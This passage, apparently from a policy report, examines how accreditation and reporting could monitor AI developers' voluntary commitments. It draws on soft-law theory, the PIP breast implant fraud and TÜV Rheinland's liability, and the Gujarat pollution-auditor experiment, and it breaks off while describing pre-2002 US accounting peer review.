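# Accreditation and reporting as ways to monitor AI developers' voluntary commitments

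## What voluntary commitments, accreditation and reporting are

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that no law required it to make. Companies and states make such promises where an industry has developed faster than the law, or operates in too many countries for one legislature to govern. Chemical makers have promised to run safer plants, clothing brands to buy from safer factories, and governments to declare how much civil plutonium they hold.

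AI developers have made many such promises, from pledges at the White House in 2023 to a White House accord in 2026. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, let outsiders test them, guard them against theft, label AI-generated content and share what they learn about risks with governments. Several have also published their own policies, called safety frameworks, on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them.

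These promises are public, but it is hard to check whether companies keep them because the companies hold most of the evidence. Older industries have dealt with this problem mainly through accreditation and reporting, neither of which needs a statute to start. In accreditation, an outside body checks the company, and an authoritative body above it vouches that the checker is competent and impartial. In reporting, companies or states regularly send specified information to an authority.

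### Soft law and its three dimensions

Lawyers class voluntary commitments as soft law, meaning rules or promises that are intended to guide conduct but that no court enforces as such. The usual account of what makes a rule hard or soft comes from international relations, where Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, described rules along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is the degree to which it unambiguously defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is the degree to which third parties have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Each can vary independently of the others.

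Take a bakery that promises to keep nuts out of its bread. No law obliges it to do without nuts. The promise can be soft or hard on each dimension separately (the figure for nut protein is invented):

| Dimension | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The bakery's website says "we aim to keep nuts out of our bread" | The same promise is a term in the contract with a supermarket, which can sue over it |
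| Precision | The bread is "nut-safe" | No loaf contains more than 2 milligrams of nut protein per kilogram, by a named test on one loaf from every batch |
| Delegation | The bakery decides whether a batch broke the promise | An outside arbitrator decides, and the bakery has agreed to accept the ruling |

Real agreements mix these freely. Abbott and colleagues' examples include the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which is legally binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise, but its signatories expressly declined to make it legally binding. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, uses very broad words, but it is hard law in practice because courts have spent more than a century deciding what those words cover.

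The Sherman Act also shows that how much a rule's vagueness matters depends on who interprets it. Where a court or agency can interpret a vague rule, the vagueness gives that body power. Where no such body exists, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the actors the rule is supposed to govern interpret it themselves. Some treaty clauses are so general that nobody can meaningfully say whether a state has complied. The same is true of a company's promise to "develop AI responsibly" if the company alone decides what counts as responsible.

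A precise commitment can still be less strict than a vague one. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour on a road and take "slowly" to mean 40, a "drive slowly" sign will slow them more than a speed limit of 55. Precise wording can also include explicit loopholes. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

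Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition. They wanted to ask whether harder rules get more compliance, which they could not do if compliance were part of what "hard" means. States do sign formally binding treaties that they expect nobody to observe once interests change. Abbott and colleagues also did not claim that harder is always better, since softer arrangements sometimes suit parties who could never agree on anything firmer. The three dimensions therefore describe a promise well, but they don't show whether the company that made it has any reason to keep it.

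### Monitoring and enforcement

Monitoring means finding out whether someone kept a promise, and enforcement means imposing consequences if they didn't. If a bakery promises nut-free bread, a laboratory that tests a loaf for nut protein is monitoring that promise, and a supermarket that cancels its order because of the result is enforcing it. A scheme can easily have one without the other. An inspector may write reports that nobody acts on, or a contract may set a large penalty for a breach that nobody can detect.

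Voluntary standards can be enforced without a court. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the example of stem cell research. The top academic journals publish stem cell work only from researchers who can show that they followed agreed standards, and being unable to publish is a heavy penalty for a scientist. Marchant also pointed to insurers, who can refuse to cover a company that ignores its industry's guidelines. Fear of regulation can have a similar effect. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recounts how video game publishers set up their own age-rating system to avoid government regulation.

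A legal backstop is a law that does not require a promise but can punish breaking it or lying about it. The bakery did not have to say anything about nuts, but once it has advertised nut-free bread, a law against misleading advertising may apply.

### Who checks, and what the check is

The terms used to describe checks come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write most international technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies checks by who carries them out.

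If the bakery tests its own loaves and prints "nut-free" on the bag, that is a first-party check, and the label is a self-declaration (or self-certification). The check is still first-party if a consultant does it on the bakery's behalf and under its control. So a company that hires an outside firm to review its records has not necessarily had a third-party check, even if it says it has.

If the supermarket sends its own inspector, that is a second-party, or customer, check. ISO/IEC also counts as second parties anyone else with a user's interest in the product, including consumer groups and the regulators who protect consumers. A third party is independent of the bakery and has no such interest. Independence here means freedom from the bakery's control or authority, while ISO/IEC explains impartiality as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A certifier that the bakery picks and pays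 can be formally independent and still have a strong motive to please the bakery.

What the checkers do also goes by several names, which newspapers and company announcements tend to mix up.

Testing measures a product directly. For example, a laboratory takes a loaf of bread and reports how much nut protein it found. The result applies only to that loaf on the day of the test. In AI, tests of what a model can do or tends to do are called evaluations.

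An audit is a third party's check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. The auditor visits the bakery, reads the cleaning log, compares flour deliveries with invoices and asks the night shift what happens when the almond croissants run late. An audit can reveal that a clean test result was due to luck, but it can also miss a contaminated loaf that a test would have caught.

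Certification is the final written statement in which a third party declares that the bread, the baking process or the bakery's management system meets a standard. The difference matters because a certified management system means that the bakery has procedures for controlling nuts, but its bread may still contain nuts.

Accreditation is one level above testing and certification. An accreditation body examines the laboratory or certifier, not the product, and formally finds it competent and impartial. The accreditor's authority may come from government, but ISO/IEC also allows it to come from contracts or market acceptance. Accreditors review one another under international agreements.

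Finally, reporting gives information to someone in a position to use it. The bakery might send the food authority a monthly count of batches that failed the nut test. The count is unverified until someone compares it with the bakery's records. Still, sending a false figure to an authority can be riskier for the company than printing a false slogan on a bag.

AI already has many standards, but it is less settled who can be trusted to check compliance with them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on or related to AI, and finds that firms do not know which rules to follow or which firms to hire to check compliance. Accreditation is meant to help with hiring by identifying which checkers are fit to do the job.

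A government could also make the whole chain compulsory. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to pursue them, audit those regulators, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would cover.) The structure resembles accreditation, in that a public body oversees the private checker and the private checker oversees the company, but companies could not decline to take part.

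### When a promise binds

In ordinary legal usage a promise binds if a court will enforce it. For judging AI pledges a more practical sense is useful: a promise binds a company when breaking it would cost more, on average, than it would gain. In symbols, the promise binds when

p × C > G

where p is the chance that somebody establishes the breach, C is what an established breach costs the company, and G is what the company gains by the breach. Monitoring works on p and enforcement works on C.

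The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the bakery runs a separate production line for its nut-free bread and would save £40,000 a year (G) by baking everything on one line. If the breach came out, the bakery would lose a supermarket contract worth £500,000 to it (C). With no checker, the breach would come out only if a customer fell ill and someone traced the cause. If the chance of that is 4 percent a year, the expected cost is 0.04 × £500,000 = £20,000, half of what the bakery would save, so the promise does not bind. The expected cost would equal the saving if the chance of discovery were G/C, or 8 percent a year.

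Now suppose there is an auditor. For the breach to come out, the auditor has to be there on a day when it shows, recognise it, and report it to someone who can act. If the chances of these are 50, 80 and 75 percent, then p = 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.30. With the same penalty, the expected cost rises to £150,000, and the promise binds by a wide margin.

Now suppose the bakery chooses and pays the auditor, who wants to be rehired next year, and the chance of a frank report drops from 75 percent to 15 percent. Then p is 0.06 and the expected cost is £30,000. The promise is no longer binding, although the bakery still has an auditor and very likely a certificate.

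No checker can help if G is larger than C, because p cannot exceed 1. To use invented figures again, suppose a frontier developer could earn $2 billion by skipping the tests it promised and releasing a model two months early, but would lose $500 million in business and legal costs if anyone found out. It would come out $1.5 billion ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Only a bigger penalty or a smaller gain would change that, which is a reason to doubt that better auditing alone could make AI developers keep their most expensive promises.

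If a careless laboratory also reports nuts in clean bread, an honest bakery runs some risk, q, of losing its contract too. Cheating then raises the bakery's risk of losing the contract by only p − q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × C > G. With p at 0.30 and q at 0.25, cheating adds just £25,000 to the bakery's expected loss on the £500,000 contract. The competence that accreditors look for is supposed to keep q low as well as p high.

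The formula simplifies a good deal. Managers act on their own guesses about p and C, which may be far off, and some people keep promises simply because they made them. The formula also implies that a kept promise is weak evidence that the promise was binding, since the company may have wanted to do the thing anyway. Marchant said in the Carnegie Council article that guidelines work better when every company has its own motive to follow them, such as making its products compatible with everyone else's, and that AI poses the harder problem of getting companies to follow guidelines that reduce profits. G is close to zero when companies have such a motive and large in the cases that people worry about.

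### What early AI soft law contained

In 2021, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant released a public database of AI soft-law programmes from around the world, which they describe in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. It is the one large count of how many AI promises came with any mechanism for carrying them out. It holds 634 programmes dating from 2001 to 2019, about 90 percent of them from 2017 or later. Governments were heavily involved, and the public sector alone created 36 percent.

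About 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. *Regulating Machine Learning* (Marchant, 2023) puts the figure at 31 percent. This overstates how common checking was, because Gutierrez and Marchant counted internal arrangements, such as staff training, a dedicated budget or an executive's personal backing, as well as verification by third parties. The breakdown by type in *Soft law 2.0* also suggests that checking was uncommon, with 344 programmes classed as recommendations or strategies, 158 as statements of principles, and only 16, or 2.5 percent, as certification or voluntary programmes.

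The database stops at the end of 2019, before any of the frontier developers' pledges to governments. It also relies on what each programme disclosed, so it would miss a mechanism that existed in private and count one that was disclosed but never put into practice. It does show that most AI soft law before 2020 gave the public no way to learn whether anyone followed it.

### Five facts for comparing schemes

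Schemes in chemicals, aviation and AI differ in almost every detail, but five facts about each scheme largely determine p, C and G.

It matters who wrote the standard. A company that wrote its own can word it so that hardly anything counts as a breach, or rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Standards written by a whole industry raise a different worry, which Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. The committee that writes them decides how much risk to accept in return for how much benefit, which is a choice about values, and citizens cannot vote the committee out.

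Another is who checks and what they can access. An auditor who can open any cupboard in the bakery at any hour is far more likely to find almonds than one who is only sent documents. Similarly, someone checking an AI developer might see only the public product, or might also have access to unreleased models, internal test results and staff.

Another fact is who chooses and pays the checker, which largely decides whether a bad finding appears in the final report. Who receives the findings also matters, because customers, insurers and regulators can only punish a breach they hear about. A report that goes only to the bakery's owner adds nothing to C. The last fact is what happens after a failure, which might be a lost contract, a fine, a withdrawn certificate, a deadline for repairs, or nothing.

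## The international accreditation system and the PIP breast implant fraud

Suppose the bakery displays a certificate stating that its food-safety management system meets ISO 22000, the international standard for such systems. A certifier issued the certificate, the national accreditation body assessed the certifier, and the accreditation bodies of other countries assess the national body. Each of these three levels works to its own ISO/IEC standard.

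### One certificate, followed up the chain

A certifier of management systems works under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its first audit has two stages. The auditors read the bakery's documents to judge whether it is ready, then go on site to check, from a sample of records, interviews and observations, whether staff follow the procedures. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier does a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and a full audit before the certificate expires. It agrees audit dates with the bakery in advance, but can come at short notice to look into a complaint.

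If the bakery seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, or refuses an audit, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for six months at most. If the bakery still hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers.

A certificate for the bread itself comes under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products. The certifier collects evidence about the bread, often from a laboratory, and the rules of the particular scheme decide how often it returns. The laboratory works under ISO/IEC 17025, which requires it to show that its staff can do the test, that its instruments are calibrated, that its method is sound, and that it knows how uncertain its results are. It also compares its results with those of other laboratories. These checks don't cover where the loaf came from. If the bakery bakes a special loaf and sends it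 to the laboratory, the result may be accurate for that loaf but may not apply to the bread the bakery sells.

Certifiers and laboratories in turn apply to a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, which works under ISO/IEC 17011. Its assessors read the certifier's files, interview its staff and observe some of its audits. They return at least every two years and repeat the full assessment at least every five years. The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw accreditation, or limit it to the fields in which the certifier still performs well. A certifier without accreditation can usually still sell certificates, but customers and regulators who require accredited ones will not accept them.

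No higher authority oversees the national accreditation bodies, so they check one another. Roughly every four years, each body undergoes a peer evaluation, in which assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies check it against ISO/IEC 17011 and observe its work. A body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose signatories accept each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The other signatories can suspend a body that falls short. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI management systems fit into the same system, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets the requirements for their certifiers.

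### Mutual recognition without a treaty

Until the end of 2025 two associations ran these arrangements, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and inspection and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification. They have since merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation, which took over their work on 1 January 2026 with a single recognition arrangement (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026). IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) carries a notice that IAF has ceased operations. Accreditations issued under the old arrangements remain valid, and regional groups continue to support the peer evaluations.

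The new organisation is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. It brings together accreditation bodies, regional groups and other stakeholders, and its arrangement is not a treaty between states. On Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions, the system is strong on precision and delegation, because its standards are detailed and outsiders apply them at every level. It is weak on obligation, and the main penalty for an accreditation body is losing its peers' recognition.

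States decide where to make accreditation binding. Under the EU's Regulation 765/2008, each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, and public authorities must accept the accreditations of any such body that has passed peer evaluation. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio devices in the United States, while public bodies judge only the auditors. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. The paper found more public involvement where harm to outsiders could be severe and rules were costly to verify. An implant that stays inside a patient for years seems to fit that description, yet the EU left the checking of implants largely to private companies.

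### How private bodies certify medical devices in the EU

In the EU's product safety system, legislators set essential requirements and three European standards bodies write the technical detail. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that the law presumes a product meeting the technical standard also meets the essential requirements. The manufacturer shows compliance by putting the CE mark on the product. For low-risk products, it can do so without any outside check before sale.

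Riskier products need a notified body, a certifier that a member state has judged competent and notified to the European Commission. Most notified bodies are private firms. Breast implants moved into the highest risk class, Class III, in 2003. Under the directive then in force, Directive 93/42, a notified body had to audit the manufacturer's quality system, examine the product's design dossier, and carry out surveillance afterwards.

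The directive gave notified bodies plenty of access to manufacturers. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), a ruling by the EU's highest court on the PIP case, lists their powers to demand any relevant information, visit without warning, and carry out or order tests during such visits. But the manufacturer chose the notified body and received the surveillance report. A notified body had to inform the authorities if it suspended, withdrew or restricted a certificate, or if the authorities might need to step in.

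PIP's commitment was a legal requirement, not a voluntary one. A company could not legally sell implants in the EU without the certificate, and it risked prosecution if it used an unapproved material. In the formula p × C > G, the consequences of an established breach (C) were already severe, so the case mostly tests whether certification could establish one.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

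Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that Jean-Claude Mas founded in 1991 to make breast implants. To save money, it began filling some of them with a much cheaper industrial silicone gel instead of the medical gel named in its approved design. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date the decision to around 2000. A French appeal court put the start of the fraudulent use at the end of 2002, according to a ruling by France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation (2023). PIP mixed approved and unapproved implants at random, so neither patients nor surgeons could tell which gel an implant contained.

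PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, as its notified body. The CJEU's judgment records eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, during which TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* reports 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules. Before each visit PIP had time to hide the industrial gel, and it showed the auditors documents describing a process that used only the approved gel.

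PIP's purchases were harder to hide. In a hypothetical case where each implant holds 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need six tonnes. A company that made that many but bought only two tonnes of approved gel must have filled more than 13,000 of them with something else, unless it had stock left over. An auditor could find this discrepancy without a laboratory by comparing the purchase orders with the production count.

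In the main ruling on the case, the Cour de cassation (2023) recounted the Paris appeal court's findings that from 2002 PIP's actual purchases of approved gel were too small for the number of implants it made, and that it bought none in 2004. The auditors were on site from 24 to 26 November 2004. The Paris court also found that they had checked raw materials by looking at purchase orders, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in the CJEU's judgment that TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records. The CJEU took its facts from the German court that referred the case, while the Paris court examined the evidence itself.

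TÜV Rheinland's lawyers answered that the comparison was much more complicated than it sounded. PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier and made other kinds of implants. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how many implants of one type PIP had made, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. The lawyers said auditors normally work by sampling and had no reason to make this comparison unless something made them suspect the filling gel. This is a fair description of ordinary auditing, but it is less persuasive for a year in which PIP, a leading maker of silicone implants, bought none of its approved filling.

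Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's account would help TÜV Rheinland more. They write that PIP kept the industrial gel out of its books and falsified invoices so that purchases of medical gel looked normal. If so, the totals would have matched, and comparing them would not have revealed the fraud. The Paris court, however, found that the shortfall was visible in accounts available to the auditors, and that PIP took no special care to hide its orders of unapproved products except during audits.

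There were other warning signs. Over several audits, the auditors recorded large, recurring departures from the approved quality system, in sterilisation and in the handling of complaints and incident reports. The Paris court found that they played down these problems and recommended keeping the certificate. A subsidiary, TÜV Rheinland France, did most of the auditing and also managed PIP's commercial relations with the German parent, including setting the parent's fee. The court saw this as part of a growing closeness between the subsidiary and PIP. Studies of factory and company auditors have tested how far such relationships distort what auditors report.

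### Who found the fraud

Reporting, rather than certification, led to the discovery of the fraud. According to *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013), a report by the French medicines and devices regulator ANSM, a surgeon had raised concerns and reports of incidents with the implants were rising. The regulator, then called Afssaps, asked PIP for an explanation, without success. It inspected the company from 16 to 18 March 2010 and passed its findings to the public prosecutor. According to DGS/Afssaps' *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, it suspended sales of the implants on 29 March. TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates once the fraud was known.

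Reporting was slow too. TÜV Rheinland's lawyers cited official French figures that put the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's implants at around 0.04 percent between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers, and showed a rise only at the end of 2009. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances, le rapport PIP dévoile ses recommandations* describes an official report acknowledging that the French regulator had also failed to act on signals from abroad, notably the US Food and Drug Administration's refusal in 2000 to approve PIP's implants.

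Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants by 2010, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen. About 30,000 of them were in France, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that more than 18,000 of the French women had their implants removed, many as a precaution. ANSM (2013) counted 3,263 ruptured implants reported in 2,703 French patients by the end of 2012. Nobody knows exactly how many women received industrial gel, because many countries kept no adequate register of implants and PIP used the two gels at random.

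### What accreditation could not have caught

If an assessor from an accreditation body had accompanied the auditors to PIP in November 2004, the assessor would probably have seen qualified people arrive on the agreed date, sample the records, write up the departures from requirements they found and follow up on corrections. This is largely what the standards for certifiers require. The assessor's job is to judge how the auditors work, so the assessor would have had no more reason than the auditors to compare gel purchases with output.

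Accreditation can confirm that a certifier is competent and follows procedure, but not facts the certifier never examined, because every body above the certifier relies on the certifier's work. Another layer of accreditation, or a more rigorous peer evaluation, would not have uncovered PIP's use of industrial gel. Germany's authority for notified bodies did question TÜV Rheinland in 2007, but about slow handling of incident reports, which is a matter of procedure.

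Accreditation mainly makes auditors more likely to recognise and report a breach, and does little to ensure that they are present when it is visible. Because visits were announced and PIP hid the gel, auditors had almost no chance of seeing the breach on the factory floor. Their only real opportunity to find it was in the paperwork, and whether they were required to examine that paperwork became a legal question.

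### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, four years after the November 2004 audit, and had them removed in 2012, by which time PIP was insolvent. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification exists to let manufacturers sell their products, not to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU what EU law required.

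In February 2017 the CJEU held that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine business records. The directive said that notified bodies "may" do these things, but the court rejected some parties' argument that they were therefore entirely optional. It reasoned that although notified bodies need discretion, their duty to withdraw certificates from products that don't comply would be "a dead letter" if they could ignore evidence of a breach. A notified body therefore has "a duty to be alert", and once it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job.

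The CJEU also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the notified body's work is meant to protect the people who ultimately receive the device. National law determines whether patients can claim damages from a negligent notified body, but it must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

Under the ruling, a notified body must investigate when it has evidence, but it has no general duty to look for evidence, and a careful fraud is designed to leave none. A certifier that examines little is also less likely to find something that would oblige it to examine more. The duty therefore depends on what counts as evidence, and on whether a certifier can plead ignorance of figures already in its own files. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

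### What the French courts decided

French courts disagreed for a decade over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in a case brought by distributors and several hundred patients. The Aix-en-Provence appeal court reversed the judgment in 2015, finding that the company had met its obligations as a certifier. In 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed the 2015 decision and sent the case to the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

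The Aix-en-Provence court of appeal meanwhile heard a second, larger group of cases and reached the opposite conclusion from its 2015 ruling. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) describes the mismatch between the amount of gel bought and the number of implants made as obvious over several years. The court held that this mismatch should have led to surprise inspections, which would have exposed the fraud. It accepted the claims of 13,456 women and upheld an advance of €3,000 to each, about €40 million in total before any final compensation. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 women because their documents did not establish that they had the certified model.

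In May 2021, judges in Paris held TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary responsible only from 1 September 2006. They found that by then there were enough warning signs to justify an unannounced inspection, which would certainly have uncovered the drums of industrial gel. The official French report, however, had suggested that even an unannounced inspection might not have exposed such an elaborate deception.

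The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of liability in May 2023 but rejected the 2006 starting date in one distributor's case. It held that the Paris judges had contradicted themselves. They had found that gel purchases were visibly too low before 2006, and such a shortfall could justify an unannounced visit. The court sent that point to the appeal court in Lyon. On the question Schmitt left open, the French courts therefore count figures in the records an auditor has checked as evidence, even if the auditor never added them up.

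TÜV Rheinland has not accepted blame. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company points out that the criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland, and that its task was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. Both points are compatible with the civil rulings, since a certifier can be the victim of a fraud and also negligent in missing it. The company also notes that the Cour de cassation fully or partly quashed the judgments of three appeal courts in these decisions, and that more appeals are possible.

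Compensation has come slowly. In early 2023 the Aix-en-Provence court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In January 2026, almost 16 years after the inspection, the Toulon commercial court ordered final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 for 371 women, most of them British. Their lawyer told the Spanish news agency EFE that this was the first of a series of decisions. A certifier deciding how thoroughly to inspect now knows that it may have to pay compensation, but only after a failure has come to light in some other way.

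### Unannounced audits after PIP

The European Commission also issued a recommendation that set benchmarks for unannounced audits, because notified bodies were interpreting the old rules differently. Regulation 2017/745, which replaced the directive in May 2021, made these audits a legal duty. A notified body must carry one out at random at least every five years and must not tell the manufacturer the schedule. It may combine this audit with its regular surveillance or do it separately. During the visit, it must test a sample of the devices, or a sample from the production process, against the approved design.

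For Class III devices, the regulation also requires surveillance to include a test of the materials essential to the device and, where appropriate, a comparison of the quantities of these materials made or bought with the quantities in the finished products. Nobody made that comparison at PIP. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

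At the minimum rate, PIP would have had one surprise visit between late 2002 and March 2010, or two if the first had come early in that period, instead of none. But the manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

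## Auditors of factories in Gujarat and of American companies

Audited companies in most industries choose and pay their auditors, as PIP did. Measuring how much this distorts auditors' reports is hard, because a researcher needs to know both what the auditor wrote and what was true. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, obtained both for industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, and tested what happened when the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

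### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, on dates set in advance, and measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. Their report went to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which enforces pollution limits.

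The system had safeguards on paper. The Board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certification. The Board also punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the plants studied for a violation and had utilities cut off at about one in ten.

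Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements at that price. The Board did not believe the reports, so it gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the Board ignored them, but lost.

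### The auditor's calculation

An auditor who finds a plant over the limit can report the true reading or write down a lower one. Duflo and colleagues describe the incentives in words, and a simple formula captures most of them. A false report pays when

K + S + B > p × L

where K is the future profit the auditor keeps by pleasing the client, S is the money saved by skipping measurements, B is any bribe, p is the chance of being caught, and L is what the auditor loses if caught.

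Suppose, using invented numbers, that K is $3,000, S is $500, and losing certification would cost the auditor $50,000 (L). If the chance of being caught is 2 percent, the expected loss is $1,000. The false report brings in $3,500, so it is profitable even without a bribe, and would remain so until the chance of being caught reached 7 percent.

If a regulator rechecks one in five reports, and 60 percent of the rechecks of false reports end in decertification, p rises to 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 and the expected loss rises to $6,000. The regulator could instead assign the auditors itself, which would make K zero because pleasing the plant would no longer win an auditor business. But the plant may still offer a bribe. If a truthful report would bring $4,000 in fines, the plant would pay up to that much to avoid one.

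| Arrangement | Gain without a bribe | Expected loss | Bribe needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses, no rechecks | $3,500 | $1,000 | None | False report |
| Plant chooses, rechecks | $3,500 | $6,000 | Over $2,500 | False report |
| Regulator assigns, no rechecks | $500 | $1,000 | Over $500 | False report |
| Regulator assigns, rechecks | $500 | $6,000 | Over $5,500 | True report |

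With these figures, neither remedy works alone, because auditors who are only rechecked still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and auditors who are only assigned are still cheap to bribe. Duflo and colleagues made the same argument for changing several things at once. They also noted that the fee has to cover the cost of the measurements, or even an assigned auditor will be tempted to skip them.

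### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 plants subject to private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old system.

In the treatment group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool the researchers had raised for the study, so the plant paid nothing. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits returned unannounced to remeasure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

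Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the control plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of control plants were within the limit for fine particles in chimney smoke, and 73 percent of their readings were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. In the rechecks, 59 percent of plants were over the limit, and only 19 percent of readings were in that range.

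Across all pollutants, rechecks found 55.7 percent of readings in the control group within the limits, while the auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. In the treatment group this gap was 23.4 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 80 percent. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a typical year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that did submit, the reduction was 19 points.

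Some of the excess might have come from the plants instead of the auditors, since a plant that knew its audit date could run its cleaning equipment that day. This would not easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or why audits cost less than the measurements. It also would not explain the difference between the groups, because plants in both knew their audit dates in advance. Better auditors moving to the treatment plants would not fully explain that difference either, because some firms worked in both groups in the same year and reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them.

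### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, mainly because of lower water pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants contributed to this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, and most of them apparently stayed over the limit. This is probably because the Board rarely threatened closure or cut off utilities when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but did so in more than 70 percent of cases above ten times the limit. In terms of p × C > G, honest auditors raised p for every plant, but C was large only for the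 worst polluters, so better auditing seems to have changed behaviour only where the regulator already punished what the auditors found.

The experiment cannot show which part of the treatment mattered most, because every treatment plant got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Pay for accuracy started a year later, so there is some separate evidence on it, though it is weaker. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants just as this pay began, but something else could have changed at the same time. A scheme that copies only one part of the treatment, such as central payment, may not get the same results.

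Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warned that two years may be too short to judge it, since the firms that recheck audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Peer review before 2002

American companies that sell shares to the public must have their accounts audited, and until 2002 the audit profession policed itself through peer review. Every three years, another accounting firm examined each audit firm's quality controls and a sample of its audit files. The firm under review chose and paid the reviewer, and the profession's own institute ran the programme. The large firms reviewed one another, so none had much to gain from a reputation for harshness.

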